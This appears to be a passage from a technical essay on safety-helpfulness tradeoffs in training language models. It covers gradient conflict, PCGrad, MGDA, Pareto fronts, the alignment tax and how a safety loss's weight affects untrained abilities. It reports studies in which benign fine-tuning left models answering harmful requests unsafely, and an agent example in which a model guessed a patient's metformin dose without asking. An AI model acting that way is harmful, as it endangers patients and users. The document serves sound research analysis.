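In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), Yu, Kumar and colleagues called the combination of conflicting gradients, a large difference in their sizes and high curvature the "tragic triad". They wrote that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own", since a step on the average gradient still lowers the average loss. When all three conditions hold, the larger gradient dominates the step, and because of the curvature its task improves less than expected and the other task worsens more. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task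 Learning* (2021) gives an example where training jumps back and forth between the walls of a steep valley without moving along the floor. Yu and colleagues looked for the triad in a simulated robot learning two tasks. Curvature was high throughout, and most conflicts involved gradients of very different sizes until the robot began to learn the second task.

### Removing the conflict by projection

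Their remedy, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), is a form of gradient projection. It leaves gradients alone when they agree. When they conflict, it removes from each one the part that points against the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2, \qquad g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\, g_1$$

With $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.5, 1)$, this gives $g_1' = (0.8, 0.4)$ and $g_2' = (0, 1)$. Each is at right angles to the other objective's original gradient, so a small step along it leaves that objective unchanged to first order. PCGrad then takes a step along the sum, $(0.8, 1.4)$. The table compares that step with one along the sum of the original gradients.

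| Safety gradient | Update | Change in primary loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-0.5, 1)$ | Plain sum | $-0.5\eta$ | $-0.75\eta$ |
| $(-0.5, 1)$ | PCGrad | $-0.8\eta$ | $-1.0\eta$ |
| $(-5, 10)$ | Plain sum | $+4\eta$ | $-120\eta$ |
| $(-5, 10)$ | PCGrad | $-0.8\eta$ | $-100\eta$ |

PCGrad makes the most difference for the long safety gradient, $(-5, 10)$, where it lowers the primary loss instead of raising it and gives up a sixth of the progress on safety. For the short one, $(-0.5, 1)$, part of its advantage comes from taking a larger step. Its update is 44 per cent longer than the plain sum, so a larger learning rate would have produced some of the same improvement. Yu and colleagues proved that PCGrad reaches a lower total loss than the plain sum after one step if the gradients conflict strongly enough given their difference in size, the curvature is high and the step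 is large. Only the pair with the long safety gradient meets the first of these conditions.

If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both projections are zero and training stops, even when the total loss could still fall. Yu and colleagues expect the noise in real gradients to prevent this.

### How often the gradients conflict

Reports differ widely on how often gradients from different objectives conflict. *NeuronGuard* (2026), which fine-tunes models on a user's task and a safety objective together, reports a negative dot product between the two gradients in a large fraction of steps. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are rare in large-scale language model training, where the gradients of different tasks mostly point in similar directions or are nearly perpendicular.

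The two papers train on different things and also define conflict differently. *PiKE* counts a conflict only when a task's gradient opposes the gradient of the total loss. By that test, $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$ do not conflict, because a step on their sum lowers both losses. Conflict also depends on the model. When Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned models on eight languages, the gradients of Llama 3 8B fluctuated heavily and often conflicted, while those of Qwen3 8B were mostly aligned, with occasional sharp conflicts.

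A count of conflicts also needs a baseline. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, found that in image models the gradients of different examples of one task can conflict even more than those of different tasks. The size of the gradients distinguished the tasks. So if safety and helpfulness gradients conflict in 40 per cent of steps, the developer should check how often gradients from two batches of helpfulness data conflict. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and if noise dominated them, about half of all pairs would conflict by chance.

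#### Why a cosine near zero proves little

In a space with many dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. For random vectors with $d$ entries, the typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or roughly 0.00001 for a model with 8 billion parameters. Real gradients are not random, but the cosine between two related gradients can still be tiny.

A cosine computed over the whole model can hide a modest effect in one part of it, as Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, a study of how ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety. They compared the gradient of each training example with the direction from the aligned model's weights back to the pretrained ones. The geometry is the same as in a comparison of two losses' gradients, although one of the directions here is a difference in weights. Over all parameters the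 cosines were about 0.006, even where there were significant correlations. Bach and colleagues then looked at parts of the model separately, and within each part at only the 1,000 parameters that alignment training had changed most. In one component of the last layer of a Qwen2.5 model, this raised the average cosine from 0.029 to 0.119 for the examples with the largest gradients, and from 0.027 to 0.104 for those with mid-sized gradients. The middle layers showed no such difference.

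Small conflicts can also add up. If the two gradients are equally long and their cosine is −0.006, each safety step undoes 0.6 per cent of the progress made by one step on the primary loss. Over 1,000 steps, that is six steps' worth of progress, or sixty if the safety gradient is ten times as long. Even when the dot product is exactly zero, the model can get worse at some kinds of prompt, because gains on other kinds can offset the decline in the primary loss, as they can in pooled benchmark scores.

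Most language models are trained with an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the step separately for each parameter. If the primary gradient is $g_1 = (1, 0.1)$ and the safety gradient is $g_2 = (-0.5, 10)$, their dot product is +0.5, so they do not conflict. But Adam's first step is about equally large for every parameter. This turns the safety gradient into roughly $(-1, 1)$, and the resulting step raises the primary loss by about $0.9\eta$. To predict the effect of a real training step, a developer has to compare the primary gradient with the optimiser's actual update.

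### Whether conflict predicts a loss of ability

Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, tested this on image models by counting the share of gradient pairs that conflicted in each pass through the data. Very high shares coincided with poor performance, for example early in training. Below that level, the share did not track performance, and conflicts often became more common towards the end of training while the loss was still falling. At the minimum of a sum of two losses, the gradients add up to zero, so they point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero. Some conflict late in training may therefore just mean that the model has nearly reached the best compromise for the chosen weights.

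The share of gradient conflicts also depended more on training settings than on the model. On Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes, it varied about 18 times as much with learning rate as with model depth, and 27 times as much as with model width. Yet model size clearly affected how well the tasks could share a network. The measure was still somewhat informative, since quick sketches, the image style that conflicted most with the others, also combined worst with them.

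A loss that conflicts with the primary objective can even improve performance on it. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied auxiliary losses, again in image models. Starting from the same half-trained model, they took one joint step with various weights on the auxiliary loss, then measured performance on held-out images. Gradient conflict was not strongly correlated with harm, and sometimes the harm was worse when the gradients agreed closely. They saw a similar pattern when the auxiliary loss was a penalty on large parameters, which developers use because it often improves performance on new data. Such a penalty slows progress on the training data but can keep the model from fitting quirks in that data. The KL penalty plays a similar role in preference training.

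In language models, there is also evidence of the reverse effect, where training for helpfulness damages safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They chose the examples either at random or because they ranked lowest for conflict with safety under one of two methods from earlier research. The first method ranks an example by how closely its gradient resembles the gradient of harmful training data. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that led to unsafe answers.

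| Version of the model | Before fine-tuning | 100 random examples | 100 low-conflict examples (first method) | 100 low-conflict examples (second method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Low-conflict examples did less damage in five of the six comparisons, but they still left every model unsafe more than half the time. Guo and colleagues say in their introduction that this rules out conflict as the primary cause. They later say that conflict affects how severe the damage is but is not necessary for it, which fits the results better. Even this claim may be slightly too strong, because the lowest-ranked examples could still conflict somewhat with safety, and the gradients change over five passes through the data.

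### Conflict in particular attention heads

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, looked for conflict inside the model, in its attention heads. These are the units in each layer that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. For each head $h$ they computed the two gradients on that head's parameters alone, from 500 harmful prompts and 500 questions from MMLU, and turned the cosine into a score between 0 and 1:

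$$O(h) = \frac{1 - \cos\big(g_{\text{safe}}(h),\, g_{\text{util}}(h)\big)}{2}$$

Cai and colleagues then switched off each head in turn and ranked the heads by how much this changed the model's MMLU accuracy and its refusals. The final score multiplies $O(h)$ by a factor that is large when a head matters more for MMLU than for refusals. They sorted the heads by this score into four equal groups and fine-tuned one group at a time on 10,000 examples, half harmful and half benign, with all other heads frozen.

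The table gives average scores on four capability benchmarks and three safety benchmarks, as capability / safety.

| Heads trained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Quarter with highest conflict scores | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
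| Quarter with lowest conflict scores | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

On Llama and Qwen, training the low-scoring heads produced a safer and more capable model than training the high-scoring ones. On Mistral, it preserved 13 more points of capability but gained 5 fewer points of safety, so the comparison is less clear.

The score that predicts these losses includes more than gradient conflict. Cai and colleagues calculated the capability lost per point of safety gained for each group of heads, and correlated it with the group's score. For losses on MMLU, the correlation with the full score was between 0.94 and 1.00 on all three models. With gradient conflict alone, it was 0.67 on Mistral, 0.52 on Qwen and −0.13 on Llama. On Llama, conflict alone was therefore not a useful predictor of which heads would lose the most on MMLU, though it correlated at 0.96 with the loss averaged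 over all four benchmarks. Each of these correlations comes from only four groups of heads, so it must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant.

Cai and colleagues also trained the high-scoring heads with PCGrad, which is a more direct test of whether conflict causes the loss. Safety stayed within 2 points of its previous level on every model. Average capability rose from 19.3 to 34.9 on Mistral and from 56.0 to 62.0 on Llama, so conflict probably caused much of the loss on those two models. On Qwen it rose only from 54.8 to 55.7, possibly because the protected gradients came from MMLU questions, while most of Qwen's loss was in mathematics.

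The choice of questions also affects the ranking of the heads. When Cai and colleagues computed the scores from GSM8K problems instead, the lowest-scoring heads were no longer the best to train. Training them on Llama left an average capability of 54.7, compared with 62.1 for the group with the next-lowest scores. They suggest that mathematical reasoning can continue without any single head, so switching heads off one at a time underestimates how much they matter. Cai and colleagues also trained only the part of each head that computes its queries, not the layers between the attention layers, which hold most of a model's parameters.

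### From a conflict to a cost

In principle a developer could turn conflict measurements into a change in the primary loss. If training makes small updates $-\eta\, d_t$ at steps $t = 1, \dots, T$, the total change is

$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_1(\theta_t) \cdot d_t$$

The developer would have to measure the primary gradient at every step and compare it with the actual update. Measuring at one step gives only one term of this sum, and later terms can have the opposite sign. To isolate the effect of the safety objective, the developer would also need the same sum for a second run without it. By then the developer has both models, and testing them takes less compute and covers abilities that the training loss doesn't measure.

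Conflict measurements are more useful during training. If the gradient of the primary objective keeps opposing the combined update, that suggests the safety loss has too much weight, and a map of conflict across the model suggests which parts to leave unchanged. But a gradient only describes the loss near the current parameters, so it cannot show whether a model with quite different parameters would be better on both objectives.

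## Pareto stationarity and whether a tradeoff is unavoidable

Suppose every small change that makes a model safer also makes it less helpful. The model may be as good as it can be, in which case making it any safer must make it less helpful. Or a better model may exist that small changes do not reach. Multi-objective optimisation, the study of minimising several losses at once, has terms for these two situations.

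One model dominates another if it is a Pareto improvement on it, with the losses as the measures. A model is Pareto optimal if no attainable model dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of outcomes that Pareto optimal models reach. A model is Pareto stationary if some weighted average of its gradients is zero. For a primary gradient $g_1$ and a safety gradient $g_2$, this means that

$$\alpha\, g_1 + (1-\alpha)\, g_2 = 0 \quad \text{for some } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

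With two losses, a model is Pareto stationary only if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or at least one is zero. Otherwise some small step lowers both losses, so the model cannot be Pareto optimal. Every Pareto optimal model is therefore Pareto stationary.

The reverse is false. Take again a single parameter $z$ with a primary loss of $z^2$ and a safety loss of $(z-1)^2$. Between 0 and 1 the gradients have opposite signs, so every value of $z$ there is Pareto stationary. Every value is also Pareto optimal, because lowering either loss raises the other. Now change the losses to

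$$L_1 = \min\big(z^2 + 1,\; (z-10)^2\big), \qquad L_2 = \min\big((z-1)^2 + 1,\; (z-10)^2\big)$$

Between 0 and 1, both losses are 1 higher than before, with the same gradients and curvature. But at $z = 10$ both losses are zero, so that model dominates all the others. Someone who measured the gradients at $z = 0.5$ could not tell whether the tradeoff there was unavoidable.

The original two losses are convex, meaning that each graph is a single bowl. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) explains that if all the losses are convex, a Pareto stationary model is at least weakly Pareto optimal, so no other model is better on every loss. If the losses are strictly convex, with no flat stretches, the model is Pareto optimal. Neural network losses are not convex, so neither guarantee applies to them.

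*Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (Celik, Raimundo and Valera, 2026) calls a conflict strong if the objectives compete, and weak if they are compatible but training gets stuck at a poor compromise. It lists helpfulness and harmlessness as an example of strong conflict. Some requests force a choice between the two, but how much of the loss in a given training run comes from such requests has to be measured.

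### Steps that lower both losses

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for a step that lowers every loss, and stops when there is none. Désidéri published it in 2012, and Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to large neural networks. At each step it chooses the weights that make the weighted average of the gradients as short as possible. For two losses the best weight on $g_1$ is

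$$\hat\alpha = \frac{(g_2 - g_1) \cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}$$

rounded up to 0 or down to 1 if it falls outside that range. If the resulting average is not zero, a small step along it lowers both losses. If it is zero, the model is Pareto stationary.

For $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.5, 1)$, the conflicting pair from the discussion of gradient projection, $\hat\alpha$ is 0.54 and the weighted average is $(0.31, 0.46)$. A descent step of size $\eta$ along this average lowers each loss by about $0.31\eta$. If the safety gradient $g_2$ is ten times as long, MGDA reduces its weight from 0.46 to 0.04, and the two losses again fall by equal amounts. A large safety gradient therefore cannot dominate the update the way it does in a plain sum.

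Now let $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-3, 0)$. The formula gives $\hat\alpha = 12/16 = 3/4$, and

$$\tfrac{3}{4}(1, 0) + \tfrac{1}{4}(-3, 0) = (0, 0)$$

so MGDA stops. Training on the plain sum would continue, because the sum is $(-2, 0)$. Its next step would raise the primary loss by $2\eta$ and lower the safety loss by $6\eta$. If the model is on the Pareto front, this step moves it along the front, giving up some of one objective for more of the other. The balancing weights give the rate of exchange: $3/4$ divided by $1/4$ is 3, so each unit of primary loss buys three units of safety loss. This rate holds only for small steps. To predict how it changes further along, a developer needs the curvature of the losses or gradients at other points, since the gradients at one point do not determine the shape of the front around it (*Optimization on Pareto sets* (2023) proves a general result of this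 kind).

MGDA moves a model towards the Pareto front but not along it. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* points out that MGDA can stop at any Pareto stationary point, so the starting parameters determine the final balance between the objectives. That balance may be bad. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that even a Pareto optimal model can perform unacceptably on a critical task.

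If safety training improves both safety and helpfulness, the original model was not on the Pareto front. If it improves safety but reduces helpfulness, the model may have moved from one point on the front to another, or it may have been off the front both before and after training.

### Flat directions of the primary loss

At a minimum of the primary loss, $g_1$ is zero. Putting all the weight on $g_1$ then makes the weighted average zero, so the model is Pareto stationary whatever the safety gradient is. MGDA would refuse to take even one step. This does not mean that safety must cost something. For a small change $d$ to the parameters, the primary loss rises by about

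$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature in every direction. The cost is zero if $d$ points along a flat direction, one in which the loss does not curve. Among nearby models, safety is therefore free on the primary loss only if that loss has flat directions along which safety improves.

For example, take two parameters and the losses

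$$L_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2, \qquad L_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(y-1)^2$$

At $x = y = 0$ the primary loss is at its minimum and the safety loss is 1. The primary loss is flat in $y$, so moving $y$ to 1 halves the safety loss without raising the primary loss. The other half depends on $x$, and reducing it does raise the primary loss, though only slightly at first. Moving $x$ to 0.1 lowers the safety loss by 0.095 and raises the primary loss by only 0.005, because near its minimum the primary loss rises with the square of the step. For this reason, a safety objective with a small weight could seem to leave the primary loss unchanged even without any flat directions.

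*Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) found that neural networks' loss changed little or not at all in most directions, and curved strongly in only a handful. *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks* (2023) proves that, under certain technical conditions, if a network with $n$ parameters fits $d$ data points perfectly, its loss curves upwards in $d$ independent directions and is flat in the other $n - d$. With 8 billion parameters and a million data points, more than 99.9 per cent of the directions would be flat.

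The theorem does not apply directly to preference training, whose losses do not normally reach zero. But the KL-penalised reward described earlier has only one best distribution of answers for each prompt. Once a model has reached it for the prompts in the primary data, any change to its answers on those prompts makes the primary objective worse, so the flat directions affect only its behaviour on other prompts. Teaching the model to refuse a request for a phishing email therefore makes the primary objective worse if the primary data reward a helpful answer to that request, but can leave it unchanged if the data contain nothing similar.

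But the update that teaches the refusal may also change the answers to harmless prompts that the primary data do not cover, and the primary loss would not reflect this change. Developers also usually stop training before they reach a minimum, where $g_1$ is not zero and some steps may improve both objectives.

### A shared trend line in AI agents

A tradeoff that appears in every training run is not necessarily a Pareto front, though it is easy to mistake for one. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports such a tradeoff in agents, which are models that act through software tools. The agents were tested on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a second model simulates the tools and a third scores the agent from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent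 to increase a patient's dose of metformin but does not give the new dose. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose, scoring 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

To make training data, Plaut ran 27 models on every task and paired up attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points. One set of pairs was based on safety scores, one on helpfulness scores, and one on the average of the two. Plaut used DPO to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4). Plaut trained them on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half, and never scored a trained model with the evaluator whose scores had produced its training data. The table gives average scores over the four models and two evaluators, for the lower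 of two values of DPO's $\beta$.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Both at once | 1.67 | 2.13 |

Safety training made the models much safer, and most of the gain remained after later training for helpfulness. Plaut measured the remaining gain as a share of the safety gap between safety-only and helpfulness-only training. On average, 84 per cent remained (95 per cent confidence interval 79 to 90). When helpfulness training came first, only 11 per cent of the corresponding helpfulness gap remained after safety training, and the confidence interval included zero.

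These two percentages may reflect a single finding. Each stage used the previous stage's model as its reference, so if DPO reached its exact solution each time, the effects of the two stages would multiply and their order would not matter. The two orders did end up close together. Suppose they ended at the same point on a straight line between the safety-only and helpfulness-only models. If that point kept 84 per cent of the safety gain, it would keep 16 per cent of the helpfulness gain, which is within the measured interval. On this reading, safety persisted because the safety training was much stronger than the helpfulness training. Helpfulness training alone did not raise the average helpfulness score, because a drop in Llama's score cancelled small gains in the other three models. Plaut considers ineffective helpfulness training a possible but unlikely explanation.

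The changes in safety and helpfulness across all training configurations lay close to a downward-sloping line, with an $R^2$ of 0.77. In the table, safety-only training lowered helpfulness by about 0.7 points for each point of safety gained. Training on both objectives at once only produced another point near the line.

The line does not prove that the models had reached the front. Some models in the training data, such as GPT-5, were both safe and helpful. GPT-5 averaged 2.58 for helpfulness and 2.45 for safety, higher on both than any row of the table. It is a far stronger model, so its scores alone do not show what an 8-billion-parameter model could do. But a simple strategy can also score well. An agent that points out what a request leaves open and offers clear options typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, and Qwen 2.5 7B did something similar on the metformin task. If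 a small model did this on most tasks, it would score well above the line.

The joint training also used far fewer pairs, 2,000 to 3,600 per evaluator, compared with 10,000 to 13,400 for a single objective. Training NeMo on helpfulness alone slightly improved both measures, by 0.13 points for helpfulness and 0.16 for safety. If these gains are more than noise, the original NeMo was not on the front either. The line describes the results of DPO with these data on one benchmark. A better training method, or more examples of agents that are both safe and helpful, might produce models above it.

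### A geometric theory of the alignment tax

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) derives a front from a theory about a model's internal representation, the list of numbers the model computes at some layer while processing a text. Young assumes that safety and a capability each correspond to a direction in the space of these representations, given by unit vectors $v$ and $c$ at an angle $\alpha$ to each other. Safety training shifts the representation by $\delta$, which changes safety by $\Delta_S = v \cdot \delta$ and capability by $\Delta_C = c \cdot \delta$. The KL penalty limits the length of $\delta$ to $B$.

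To find the front, fix the change in capability at $\Delta_C$. This determines the part of the shift that lies along $c$. The rest, of length at most $\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$, must be at right angles to $c$. Since $v$ has a component of $\cos\alpha$ along $c$ and $\sin\alpha$ at right angles to it, the largest possible gain in safety is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha \sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

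This equation traces part of an ellipse. Young defines the tax rate $\tau$ as the squared length of the projection of $v$ onto the span of the capability directions. For a single capability, $\tau = \cos^2\alpha$. If the capability must stay unchanged, training can increase safety by at most $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$.

The algebra is correct, but squaring the cosine discards its sign. Angles of 60 and 120 degrees both give a tax rate of 0.25, even though moving towards safety improves the capability at 60 degrees, where the cosine is 0.5, and harms it at 120 degrees, where the cosine is −0.5. The table applies Young's formula to five angles.

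| Angle | Tax rate $\tau$ | Capability change at maximum safety | Most safety, capability fixed | Most safety, capability free to rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | $+B$ | 0 | $B$ |
| 60° | 0.25 | $+0.5B$ | $0.87B$ | $B$ |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | $B$ | $B$ |
| 120° | 0.25 | $-0.5B$ | $0.87B$ | $0.87B$ |
| 180° | 1 | $-B$ | 0 | 0 |

The tax rate measures how much safety a developer gives up by forbidding any change in the capability, even an improvement. Few developers would want that rule. If the capability is allowed to rise but not fall, there is no tax at any angle up to 90 degrees.

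Young makes the same mistake in the text when describing an angle of zero, writing that "the tradeoff is linear and unavoidable" and that any gain in safety reduces capability by nearly as much. But the front at zero degrees is $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so safety and capability rise together. Young's description fits an angle of 180 degrees. The theory does include the sign, since Young has a result called "negative tax" in which improving a capability also improves safety. Only the headline measure omits it, and a developer could restore it by reporting the cosine for each capability.

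Young also splits the tax rate into two parts:

$$\tau = \tau_0 + R(d)$$

The packing residual $R(d)$ arises because a model represents more features than its representation has dimensions, so unrelated features cannot all be at right angles. The typical cosine between random directions in $d$ dimensions is $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $m$ unrelated capabilities add about $m/d$ to the tax. With 100 such capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, they add 0.024, which reduces the safety available at no change in capability by only about 1 per cent. The residual shrinks as models grow, unless the number of capabilities grows as fast as $d$.

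The irreducible part $\tau_0$ comes from overlap in the tasks themselves, and a larger model would not remove it. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same skills as manipulation. But $\tau_0$ is also a sum of squares, so it is positive whether the overlap helps or hurts. If careful reasoning makes a model both safer and better at mathematics, that permanent benefit would count as an irreducible tax.

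Young proposes measuring the tax on each task across models of increasing size to see whether it keeps falling or levels off. The paper reports no experiments. Young shows that several published results fit the theory, but acknowledges that they would fit any theory in which the tradeoff varies smoothly from none to total.

The theory is also local, like any calculation from gradients at one point, and it leaves out the curvature that matters near a minimum. Young defines a capability's direction as the gradient of its score divided by the gradient's length, so a capability that hardly responds to the shift looks the same as one that responds strongly. When a capability is already at its peak, its gradient is zero and its direction is undefined, although a large shift could still reduce the capability.

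In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety has a direction of its own in five Llama and Qwen models. They found the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most, fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. Compared with keeping the part along the same number of random directions, this made the mathematics models better at mathematics and the harmful models more harmful. The models' internal representations of harmful and helpful prompts also overlapped. The directions that safety training uses thus seem to be ones to which a model's behaviour is sensitive in general, which is some evidence against treating safety as nearly at right angles to every capability. Overlap alone cannot predict a tradeoff, however,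 since updates along the same directions made some models more capable and others more harmful.

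## How the weight on the safety loss sets its cost

Developers who add a safety loss usually choose a weight $\lambda$ and minimise $L_1 + \lambda L_2$, where $L_1$ is the primary loss and $L_2$ the safety loss, rather than choosing a point on the Pareto front directly. A small weight raises the primary loss very little, which is one reason so many safety objectives seem to have no downside. Abilities that neither loss measures can change by much more.

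### Why a small weight looks free

Suppose training on the primary loss alone has reached a minimum, where a small change $d$ to the parameters raises $L_1$ by about $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top H d$, with $H$ the Hessian. Assume that $H$ is invertible, meaning that the loss has no exactly flat directions. Adding $\lambda L_2$ moves the minimum to the point where the gradient of the sum is zero:

$$H d + \lambda g_2 \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \approx -\lambda H^{-1} g_2$$

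Here $g_2$ is the safety gradient at the old minimum. Putting this $d$ into the two losses gives

$$\Delta L_1 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\, g_2^\top H^{-1} g_2, \qquad \Delta L_2 \approx -\lambda\, g_2^\top H^{-1} g_2$$

The gain in safety is proportional to the weight $\lambda$, but the cost is proportional to $\lambda^2$, so halving $\lambda$ halves the gain and quarters the cost.

Now let $L_3$ measure an ability that training ignores, with gradient $g_3$. The old minimum of $L_1$ is generally not a minimum of $L_3$, so $g_3$ is not zero, and

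$$\Delta L_3 \approx g_3^\top d \approx -\lambda\, g_3^\top H^{-1} g_2$$

This change is proportional to $\lambda$, like the gain in safety, and it can have either sign.

For example, take two parameters and let each loss be half the squared distance from a point: $(0,0)$ for $L_1$, $(1,1)$ for $L_2$ and $(-1,0)$ for $L_3$. The minimum of $L_1 + \lambda L_2$ is where both parameters equal $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, or 0.091 for a weight of 0.1. The exact changes are:

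| Weight $\lambda$ | Rise in primary loss $L_1$ | Fall in safety loss $L_2$ | Rise in untrained loss $L_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.174 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.74 |

At a weight of 0.1, the untrained loss $L_3$ rises 12 times as much as the primary loss, and at 0.01 it rises about 100 times as much. If $L_3$ were centred at $(1,0)$ instead, it would fall by 0.083 at a weight of 0.1, so the safety objective would improve an untrained ability.

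Most benchmarks are closer to $L_3$ than to $L_1$. Preference training does not minimise errors on GSM8K, for example, so a small weight on the safety loss gives GSM8K scores no special protection. A developer who checks only the training objective, which the small weight does protect, will see almost no degradation.

The primary loss also rises more steeply the further the safety loss falls. In the example, lowering the safety loss by 0.2 raises the primary loss by 0.011, and lowering it by 0.4 raises the primary loss by 0.051. Doubling the increase measured with a mild safety objective would therefore underestimate the increase from a stricter one by more than a factor of two.

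If training lowers the weighted sum of the two losses, the primary loss cannot have risen by more than $\lambda$ times the fall in the safety loss. This bound needs no approximation, but no such bound applies to $L_3$. When a developer mixes data instead of adding losses, a share $\rho$ of safety data corresponds to a weight of $\rho/(1-\rho)$, so the 5 per cent share in OpenAI's experiment corresponds to a weight of about 0.053.

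### The same result for a model's answers

In preference training with a KL penalty, the same pattern appears in the answers themselves. Let $R$ be the helpfulness reward and $C$ the harm score. With a fixed weight, the exact solution used in deriving DPO still applies, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes, and the reward becomes $R - \lambda C$:

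$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Let $T$ be any other score of an answer, such as its length or correctness. Differentiating its average with respect to the weight gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}[T] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{Cov}(T, C)$$

where the covariance is over the model's answers to one prompt. If more detailed answers tend to get higher harm scores, the safety objective makes answers less detailed, in proportion to its weight. The primary objective, which is the reward minus the KL penalty, falls only by about $\lambda^2\, \mathrm{Var}(C) / 2\beta$. The reward alone has no such protection, because at the optimum a change in reward can be offset by a change in the KL penalty. A developer who reports only the reward might therefore see a larger loss, or even a gain.

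The formula also shows that the weight's effect depends on $\beta$. A weight of 0.01 with $\beta = 0.1$ changes the relative probabilities of answers by the same factors as a weight of 0.002 with InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02.

### Where the approximation fails

The increase in primary loss is roughly proportional to $\lambda^2$ only when starting from a minimum of that loss. Training usually stops before reaching a minimum, and then the safety objective changes the primary loss by about $g_1^\top d$, which is proportional to $\lambda$ and can be positive or negative.

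The weight must also be small compared with the curvature of the primary loss, not just small in itself. Suppose the primary loss in the example is a hundred times flatter in $y$, so that

$$L_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.01)\,y^2$$

With a weight of 0.1, the approximation predicts a rise of 0.505 in the primary loss. The true rise is 0.008, the same as before, because $y$ stops at 0.91, near the safety minimum. But an untrained loss centred at $(0,-1)$ rises from 0.5 to 1.83. If the primary loss were exactly flat in $y$, $H$ would not be invertible, and with enough training $y would move to 1 for any positive weight, though more slowly for a smaller one. Since the loss of a real network is nearly flat in most directions, the damage to an untrained ability may depend as much on the length of safety training as on the weight.

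Finally, the derivation assumes constant curvature. If the loss has many local minima, a large weight can lead training to a different one, where the primary loss may be higher or lower than the formula predicts.

### Whether specialised optimisers beat fixed weights

MGDA and PCGrad adjust how they combine gradients at every step, and their inventors reported better results than with a weighted sum. Two papers from 2022 tested such claims.

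Xin and colleagues trained small translation models from English into French and Chinese. They varied the share of French data from 10 to 90 per cent, tried six learning rates at each share, and used the best of the 54 models to draw a trade-off front. Then they trained models with MGDA, PCGrad and three other specialised optimisers. These models all fell on the same front as the fixed-weight models. In most runs the optimisers' weights barely changed during training, so using them amounted to choosing a fixed weight.

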